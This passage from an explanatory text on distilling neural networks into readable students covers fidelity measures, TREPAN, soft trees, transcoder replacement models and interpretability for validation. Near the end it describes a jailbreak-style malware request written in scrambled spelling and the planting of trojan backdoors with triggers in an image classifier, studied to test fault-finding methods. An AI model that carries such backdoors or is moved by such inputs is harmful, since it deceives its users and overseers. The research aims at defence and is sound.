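| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Soft label, T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

At T = 3, the three exponentials are e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.39, e<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.72 and e<sup>0</sup> = 1, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives the last row. The wolf and cat probabilities at T = 1 are too close to zero to affect the student's training much, but at T = 3 the student has to learn that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat.

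Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>, where q<sub>i</sub> is the student's probability at the same temperature. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1. If the correct labels are available, adding a second term for them helps, usually with a much lower weight. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared differences between the two models' scores, if each set of scores has a mean of zero.

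Hinton and colleagues showed how much soft labels can convey by removing every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The student had learned the shape of a 3 entirely from the teacher's soft labels for other digits.

The best temperature depends on the size of the student. When the student had only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones, probably because a student too small to match all the teacher's scores does better if it ignores the lowest ones. The same may apply to readable students, which are also small.

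### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity compares the student with the teacher, while accuracy compares it with the correct answers. When the output is a category, fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the two models agree:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ<sub>x</sub> 1[g(x) = f(x)]

Here f is the teacher, g is the student, n is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 when their outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. If a teacher is right on 90% of inputs and a student agrees with it on 95%, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether they disagree where the teacher is right or where it is wrong.

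A student's overall fidelity can hide large differences between its parts. For a decision tree, *ReasonX* (2026) also defines fidelity at a single leaf, as the estimated probability that the teacher gives the leaf's answer for inputs that reach it. A tree with 95% fidelity overall might have a leaf with 60%, which makes that leaf's rule less trustworthy.

When the output is a number, researchers usually report the root mean square error, or RMSE:

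RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ<sub>x</sub> (g(x) − f(x))²]

If the teacher outputs 10, 12 and 20 and the student outputs 11, 12 and 18, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, and the RMSE is √(5/3) ≈ 1.29. A lower RMSE means the student's outputs are closer to the teacher's. RMSE is in the units of the output, so it cannot be compared between tasks, but R² can, as with probes. Even high fidelity does not show that the student reaches its answers the same way as the teacher.

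### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A decision tree is a series of tests on the input. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the label. Standard algorithms build trees from labelled examples, but every split divides the examples among the branches, so they soon run short. If 400 examples are halved at each of four successive splits, only 25 reach each node. A trained network removes this limit because it can label as many new inputs as needed.

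Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this idea in an algorithm called TREPAN, which they published in 1995. It works as follows:

1. Use the network to label all the training examples. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. This is the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that end there.
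3. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, generate more. Draw a random value for each input variable from its distribution in the training data, respect the tests on the path to the leaf, and have the network label the result.
4. Find the test of one variable that best separates the labels. Then try adding conditions to make an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions are true".
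5. For each new branch, generate further examples to check whether the network gives nearly all of them the same label. If it does, leave the branch as a leaf for good.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

In the second step, a leaf that receives 10% of inputs and agrees with the network on half of them has a value of 0.05, so it comes before a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees on 90% of them, which has a value of 0.04.

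The table compares TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the correct labels without using the network.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
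| Party of members of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters could be due to chance. They were small, with 9 to 12 tests on average. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's trees had 155 tests and TREPAN's had 10, although TREPAN's tests contained 36 conditions in total.

The promoter tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network, so it is a reasonable classifier but describes the network less well. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

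Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each variable's value separately. It can therefore generate combinations that never occur, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms, and use tests in its decision tree to describe what the network does with them.

### Soft decision trees

TREPAN suits data whose variables mean something individually, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, instead let every test use the whole image. Each node computes a weighted sum of the pixels and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

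p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here σ is the logistic function, w is the node's list of weights, called its filter, and β controls how close the node's probabilities are to 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. If an image goes right with probability 0.9 at one node and 0.8 at the next, it reaches the leaf that follows with probability 0.72. Each leaf has a fixed probability for each category, and the prediction comes from the leaf the image is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but then the explanation involves every node in the tree.

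Because the probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can train all the nodes at once. The targets combine the correct labels with the teacher's soft labels. Training penalises nodes that send nearly every image the same way, because doing so would stop them from learning.

On handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels of tests was 94.45% accurate when it learned from the correct labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from a network. The network was 99.21% accurate, so distillation closed about half the gap. It helped less on a dataset of capital letters, where a tree with nine levels improved from 78.0% to 81.0% and the teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the tree and its teacher must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the test letters, the difference between their accuracies.

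Some of the filters are easy to understand. At one node where only 3 and 8 remained likely, the filter responded to ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the first filter separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

In a tree with eight levels, explaining how one digit was classified takes only the eight filters on its path. But the whole tree has 255 filters, each with a weight for every pixel, so it is much better at explaining single decisions than at giving a global explanation. The digit tree that Frosst and Hinton show in full has only four levels and 15 filters.

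### One curve per input

For tables of data, such as medical or credit records, an additive model can be easier to read than a tree. Its output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each input variable:

g(x) = h<sub>0</sub> + h<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + h<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + h<sub>p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>)

Each h<sub>i</sub> is a curve that anyone can plot. In a model of loan risk, one curve might show how the score changes with income and another how it changes with age.

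In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Training minimised the average squared difference between the additive model's scores and the network's. Each curve in the additive model was either a set of smooth pieces joined together or a sum of many small trees.

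To check that the student model's curves reveal what a network has learned, researchers trained a network on pneumonia records after sorting measurements such as breathing rate into a few ranges. The student saw only the original measurements and the network's outputs, yet its curves had steps at the edges of the ranges. The curves also suggested how a medical network changed when it was trained for too long. They mostly became larger, rather than bumpier as the researchers had expected, which means the network had grown too confident.

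The students were at least as faithful as three other global methods on all five datasets, but their advantage varied. One of those methods, partial dependence, averages the teacher's output over the other variables. On loan data, the best student had an RMSE of 1.71, compared with 3.85 for partial dependence. On another credit dataset, the RMSEs were 0.14 and 0.16.

An additive model cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose the teacher computes x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, where both variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The closest additive model is x<sub>1</sub>/2 + x<sub>2</sub>/2 − 1/4, which has a high R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. But in this model, raising x<sub>1</sub> always has the same effect, whereas in the teacher it has no effect when x<sub>2</sub> is 0 and twice the additive model's effect when x<sub>2</sub>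 is 1. Adding terms for pairs of variables fixes this, but these terms are surfaces, which are harder to read than the curves for single variables.

### What simplicity costs

A student's fidelity depends on both its size and its form. For example, suppose the inputs are points spread evenly over a square, with x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1, and the teacher outputs "yes" when x<sub>1</sub> is greater than x<sub>2</sub>. The border between "yes" and "no" is the diagonal of the square. An ordinary decision tree can only compare one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the diagonal with steps.

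One way is to cut x<sub>1</sub> into k equal strips and set one threshold on x<sub>2</sub> in each, halfway up that strip's part of the diagonal. Every strip has a "yes" leaf and a "no" leaf, so the tree has 2k leaves. In each strip, the tree disagrees with the teacher in two small triangles with sides of 1/(2k), each with an area of 1/(8k²). Over all k strips, the disagreement adds up to k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k), so

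fidelity = 1 − 1/(4k)

This gives 75% agreement with 2 leaves, 87.5% with 4 and 96.9% with 16, the most leaves a tree can have under TREPAN's limit of 15 tests. Reaching 99% takes 50 leaves. Halving the disagreement always takes twice as many leaves, so no finite number makes the copy exact.

Yet the teacher's rule is simple, and other students can copy it exactly. A soft decision tree needs one node with weights of 1 and −1. An additive model needs two straight lines, x<sub>1</sub> and −x<sub>2</sub>, with a cut-off at zero. If the teacher instead outputs "yes" when exactly one of the variables is above 0.5, an ordinary tree with four leaves copies it exactly, while an additive model with a cut-off can agree with it on at most 75% of the square. Low fidelity may therefore mean that the student has the wrong form, even if the teacher is simple.

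### Exact copies and their size

An exact copy is possible for some teachers. A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. People can read each tree but not the combined vote. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same output as the forest for every possible input.

This is possible because a forest uses a limited number of thresholds. These divide the input space into boxes, and the vote is constant inside each box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small groups of boxes, stores the results and uses them to find the smallest tree for larger groups.

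An exact copy can be large because it has to describe every combination of the original trees' outputs. Suppose two trees have eight leaves each, and the combined output is "yes" only if both trees output "yes". Merging them means replacing each "yes" leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second. If the first tree has four "yes" leaves, the merged tree has 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 leaves. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) notes that merging n trees of size s this way may require a tree whose size grows like s<sup>n</sup>.

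Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees on six datasets. The forests averaged 51 leaves, and the exact trees with the fewest leaves averaged 227. On the breast cancer dataset, the number of leaves rose from 61 to 890, but on three datasets the exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest.

Many of an exact tree's leaves cover inputs that may never occur. The researchers took exact trees built to have as few levels as possible, which averaged 567 leaves, and removed every split that had no training examples on one side. This left 33 leaves on average and lowered accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. The pruned tree may differ from the forest wherever there was no training data. This could matter for a patient with a rare combination of traits, though not for impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man in medical records coded by sex.

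Finding the smallest exact tree, or even checking that a tree is exact, is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Useful cases may still be solvable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that software for one major class of such problems has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

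Distillation usually can't copy a neural network exactly. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that an algorithm can efficiently distil a network into a decision tree if the network's activations linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps, meaning whether an input passes all the tests on each path from the top. This is a strong assumption, and it is not known how often real networks satisfy it. Unlike TREPAN, the algorithm also needs access to the network's internals.

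### Language models as teachers

Text presents the same difficulty as photographs, since a test for a single word often explains little. One recent solution is to have the language model write the student. Much of this work concerns LLM judges, language models that grade texts. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a model writes Python functions that score an answer to a question. Each function follows one of ten grading schemes, and a filter discards functions too similar to earlier ones.

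Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, 2026) used programs to decide how well documents answer a search query. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks whether a passage mentions the organisation and whether a sentence about its founding contains 1865 or 1878. Three programs grade each document, and the label is the average of their grades, rounded down. Writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, after which grading was free. On three of the seven test collections, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as judges based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

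However, the model wrote these programs from the official grading guidelines, without fitting them to an LLM judge's decisions, so they can replace a judge but do not explain how it decides. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its language model proposes rules for classifying tabular data, and a statistical procedure arranges the rules into a tree. The tree reflects the model's knowledge of the subject, so it can fail on unfamiliar data and inherit the model's biases.

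In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a tree of rules imitates the decisions of a teacher, a language model that supervises another system and responds to reports, for example by choosing a recovery action. The tree starts with broad rules and adds detail only when the teacher contradicts one. A rule takes over from the teacher once the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode. Reports without a trusted rule still go to the teacher, so it is clear which inputs the tree does not yet cover.

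### Sixteen variables for a text classifier

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled language models that had been further trained to classify text. Their main teachers were six versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, each answering one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text message is spam or a headline is sarcastic.

Instead of testing which words a text contains, the student tests which words appear in a readout of the teacher's activations. This readout translates the activations at each position and layer into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The method has four steps:

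1. Run the texts through the classifier and keep the three highest-scoring words at each position in the later layers. Discard words that name the answer, such as "spam".
2. For each remaining word, compare how often it appears in the readout when the classifier answers "yes" and when it answers "no".
3. Keep the 16 words with the largest difference. Each becomes a variable that is 1 if the word appears anywhere in the readout for a text and 0 otherwise.
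4. Fit a weighted sum of the 16 variables to the classifier's answers. The student answers "yes" if the sum is above zero.

They also fitted logical rules with at most five conditions. The table shows the fidelity of both students on new texts, compared with always giving the classifier's most common answer and with a weighted sum based on 16 words in the text itself.

| Task | Most common answer | 16 words in the text | Logical rule | 16 variables |
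|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

Average fidelity was 88.8% with 16 variables and 76.7% with only one. For sarcasm, though, the student model disagreed with the classifier on a quarter of the texts.

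The student was much worse at reproducing the classifier's mistakes. On 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer only 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead, the figure was 63.7%. Fitting the weights to the classifier's own answers therefore added little information about where it goes wrong, which is often what people want from an explanation.

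The names of the variables can also mislead. On average, a variable's word occurred in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable was active. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active at the word "soooo", but the student still classified the text as negative because the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. In a rule, "not bad" means only that "bad" did not appear in the readout.

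The variables have some connection to what the classifier relies on. The researchers took the active variable that contributed most to the student's answer and deleted the words where it had appeared. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often, on average, than when they deleted the same number of random words. In one toxic comment, deleting "dark" and "shameless", where the readout had shown "hate", reversed the classifier's answer. Deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of one.

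The student needs the classifier's activations to compute its variables, so Gao and colleagues also trained another network, with 33 million weights, to predict those variables from the text. The weighted sum stayed readable, but its inputs now came from an opaque network. Also training this network on the classifier's answers raised average fidelity from 88.8% to 93.3%, but it predicted all 16 variables correctly for only 17.1% of the texts.

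## When does a faithful copy explain the original?

A student can match its teacher on most inputs and still misrepresent it on the ones that matter most. Suppose a bank distils its loan model into a student and tests the student on 1,000 applications, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are unusual, perhaps because the applicants have just moved to the country. The student agrees with the loan model on 940 of the ordinary applications and 10 of the unusual ones. Its fidelity is 950/1,000, or 95%, overall, but only 10/50, or 20%, on the unusual applications. If one of those 50 applicants asks why the bank turned them down, the student usually can't explain the decision, because it would have made a different one.

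A fidelity figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. If the bank opens a branch where half the applicants are unusual, and the surrogate matches the original model as often on each group as before, its fidelity there falls to about 59%, although neither model has changed. Similarly, the students of text classifiers described above agreed with the classifiers much less often on texts that the classifiers got wrong.

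*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how fidelity varies with the inputs. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict California house prices, using homes in the middle 80% by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate's fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 for those homes and for the 10% with the highest incomes, but 0.289 for the 10% with the lowest. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear for the lowest-income homes. The network may also predict similar prices for most of them, in which case even small errors would give a low R².

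### Why students fail to match their teachers

Low fidelity is unsurprising when the student is a small tree. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that student networks copied the largest teachers worst, apparently because these students were also too small. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, which makes a perfect copy possible because the student could have the same weights.

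With handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test digits. The teacher had learned from only 200 digits, and the student from the teacher's outputs on several hundred thousand handwritten characters. With CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even with artificial photographs added to the training data. When there was little training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which a faithful copy could not have been. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of several training methods reached 86% agreement.

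Some of that agreement doesn't come from copying. If one model is right on 75% of inputs and another on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither learned to imitate the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, so fidelity needs a baseline for the same reason that a probe's accuracy does.

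The results were similar with another type of network, a larger collection of photographs and a set of film reviews. Showing the student more images, or different ones, helped only slightly. The main problem was that training often failed to make the student match the teacher even on its training images. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with an identical teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

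They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still produced a poor copy. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. A good copy therefore existed, but training could not reach it from a random start.

Some readable students avoid this problem. A formula gives the best linear surrogate directly, so training cannot get stuck, and low fidelity means no linear model fits the teacher well on those inputs. But an algorithm like TREPAN, which builds a tree one test at a time, could still miss a better tree.

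### Fidelity to the model and truth about the world

A surrogate that copies its teacher perfectly also copies its mistakes. For example, the rule "snow means wolf" accurately describes how the bad classifier of huskies and wolves behaves, even though snow in a photo doesn't make the animal a wolf. To learn about the world from a surrogate, researchers have to compare it with the world as well as with the model.

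Eshbaugh trained a linear surrogate on a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. The table compares the surrogate with the network and with a linear model trained on the true costs.

| Model | R² against the network | R² against true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The linear surrogate matched the network closely but had none of its advantage over a linear model trained on the true costs. Part of this result was unavoidable because that model is the best linear fit to those costs, so no linear surrogate can beat it on the same data. The network's advantage must lie in the 8% of its variation that the surrogate misses.

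More surprisingly, the surrogate did much worse than the other linear model. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the gap of 0.11 can come only from errors that a linear correction to the network would remove. The network's errors total 0.13 of the variation in costs, so most of them would have to be of this kind. The network may therefore have been a poor fit, and the surrogate of a better-fitting network might come much closer to 0.78.

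Eshbaugh also trained a network on the curve y = x sin(x), with x between −4 and 4 and a little added noise. The network's R² was 0.98, while both linear models scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity was just as low, so anyone checking it would have known not to rely on the surrogate. With insurance costs, they would have seen a fidelity of 0.92 and had no such reason for doubt.

For the California houses, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle income range and the highest incomes. The network predicted prices better in the middle range, with an RMSE of 0.519 against the surrogate's 0.718, but the surrogate was better for the highest incomes, at 0.841 against 0.927. The theoretical analysis in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) similarly finds that a student's error relative to its teacher can fall while its error on the task does not.

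### Should people use readable models instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can do serious harm, people should build a readable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, nobody can rely on it in any particular case. Exact copies do exist for some models, such as the single trees that reproduce a random forest, but they are often too large to read.

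An explanation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. This model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so if COMPAS uses them in a non-linear way, a linear model might use race to make up the difference. (This would not show that the scores are fair, since a program can disadvantage a group without using race.)

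Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed faults in the data the team could then correct. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

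This is a strong case for anyone free to choose a model for such data, but a defendant or a regulator usually has to deal with a model someone else has chosen. Rudin's three rules suggest that courts could do without COMPAS, but they do not explain the scores it has already given. Rudin accepts that companies profit from keeping their models secret and sees policy as the only remedy. Until policy changes, outsiders may have nothing better than an approximation. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would at least make their limits clear. An outsider who can query the model can check whether the approximation agrees with it on the case in question, though the two might still agree for different reasons.

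For some tasks, opaque models perform much better than readable ones. Rudin grants this for image recognition, but maintains that researchers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes field might need a completely opaque model, but had not come across one by 2018. Since then, people have started using language models for a lot of work that no readable model can do, so refusing to explain these models would leave their users without any explanation.

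A third reply is that an opaque model can help people find a readable one. Stanton and colleagues point out that large models often learn structure in data that nobody anticipated, which a good copy could pass on. TREPAN's trees did this on a small scale, since they were more accurate than trees trained only on the correct labels. Someone who then uses the tree in place of the network needs it to be accurate, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters. Rudin does not object to using opaque models as a step towards a readable one.

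### Two programs with the same output

Two models that always give the same outputs for the same inputs may still work differently inside. Suppose two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first keeps a running total, so for n = 4 it computes 1, 3, 6 and 10. The second uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, so it computes 4 × 5 = 20 and halves it to get 10. Each has 100% fidelity to the other on every possible input, but the explanation "it keeps a running total" is true only of the first. The difference can matter when conditions change. On a machine that cannot store numbers above 15, the first program still gives 10, but the second fails when it reaches 20.

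Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, makes the same point with sorting algorithms. Olah adds that if two of them had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Training a student to match the teacher's internal activity should therefore leave much less room for the student to work differently.

It does not remove them all. A third program could produce the list 1, 3, 6, 10 by applying the formula separately to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every intermediate number would match the first program's, but none would depend on the one before. Changing the 3 to a 4 partway through reveals this, because the first program then continues with 7 and 11, while the third still gives 6 and 10.

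### Copying a language model layer by layer

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained students to match internal activity in an 18-layer research language model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had already released. They built the students from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take an MLP's input and predict its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

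Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(E<sub>ℓ</sub> x<sub>ℓ</sub>)

ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> D<sub>k→ℓ</sub> a<sub>k</sub>

x<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector of that layer's feature activations, and ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

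Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers, which move information between tokens, so it copies only part of the computation. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most probable next token matched the original's 50% of the time. To exclude easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The average error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. A replacement for Haiku with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. Errors can build up because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next.

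Results for other replacement models vary widely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion weights, but it used different transcoders and a narrow set of prompts, so the figure can't be compared with the 50%. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing only the late layers of an image model had little effect on its performance, but replacing every layer for every part of the image made it clearly worse. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

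A copy that is right half the time is not good enough for studying one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They freeze the original's attention patterns and add fixed numbers, called error nodes, to make up for whatever the transcoders missed. If one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoders predict 8, the error node adds 2. The corrected model always gives the original's output on that prompt, so its perfect fidelity is no evidence that the features explain anything.

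A better question is how much of the answer depends on the error nodes. To measure this, the researchers draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the output. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", they could trace 61% of the influence on the answer to the words of the prompt and the rest to error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from similar graphs built from sparse-autoencoder features severely disrupted the model.

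One prompt was a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. As with the bank's unusual applications, a copy is likely to be least faithful on inputs unlike its training data, and those include attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

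### Checking the steps by intervening

To test whether the graphs describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside it and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as 9 + 9 would give, which fits the idea of two separate paths. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the explanation is incomplete.

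They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in the graph and measuring how the later features changed. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

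Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features together and chose the layer where this had the largest effect. The results are therefore good evidence for broad steps, such as the two paths used to add numbers, and weaker evidence for individual links.

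The cross-layer design can also hide steps. In one example, the model has to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a long chain of Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. With the cross-layer transcoder, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the original model uses that reinforcement to reach its answer, the cross-layer copy resembles the third program above, which computed every number directly from the input.

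*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical network whose steps are known. The transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour, but this evidence is preliminary.

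Transcoders for a single layer can also misrepresent how it works. Olah trained one to copy a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. One input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised that input by learning a feature specifically for it, although the original layer treats it like any other. It did so because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three.

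Olah proposes making the student match the teacher's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input. The memorised feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the tables differ even where the outputs agree. Matching the Jacobian removed the memorised feature, although some other features were still slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects an exact match to be the wrong goal in real models, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out.

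## Can these methods find faults in a model before or during use?

Validation means checking whether a model relies on acceptable patterns and will behave as intended. Developers audit the model for faults before release and monitor how it handles each request during use. A test set can reveal faults only on the kinds of input its makers thought to include. An interpretability method adds to validation if it leads people to a fault that the test set missed and an independent test confirms it.

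It is hard to measure how often a method succeeds, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. Researchers therefore plant faults themselves and test whether other people can find them.

### Planted faults in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A trojan is a backdoor in which a particular trigger causes a wrong label. There were four of each of three kinds:

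- *Patches.* A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photograph produces the label "bullfrog". A strawberry produces "goose", but only in photographs of red wolves.
- *Styles.* Redrawing a whole photograph in the texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream".
- *Objects.* A fork that happens to be in the photograph produces "cicada".

To plant a patch or style as a trigger, they altered and relabelled about one training image in 3,000. To plant an object, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering any. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a test set without the triggers would have shown only a slightly worse classifier. The patches and styles produced the wrong label at least 82% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43% of the time.

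They then synthesised images with nine methods, keeping the ten best from each method for each trojan. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. None of the methods worked for style triggers. Showing people images from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

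The Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* was among the worst. A version that uses a small network to draw the picture did much better, so the choice of remedy for noise again made a large difference. Pictures of the output unit for the wrong label were more useful than pictures of the ten inner units that raised its score most. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually recognise a trigger, and that each of them also responds to unrelated things.

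Most of the best methods came from research on attacking classifiers. Ordinary feature visualisation looks for the image x that gives category c the highest score, s<sub>c</sub>(x). The attacks look for a patch p that raises the score of many different photographs when someone pastes it into them:

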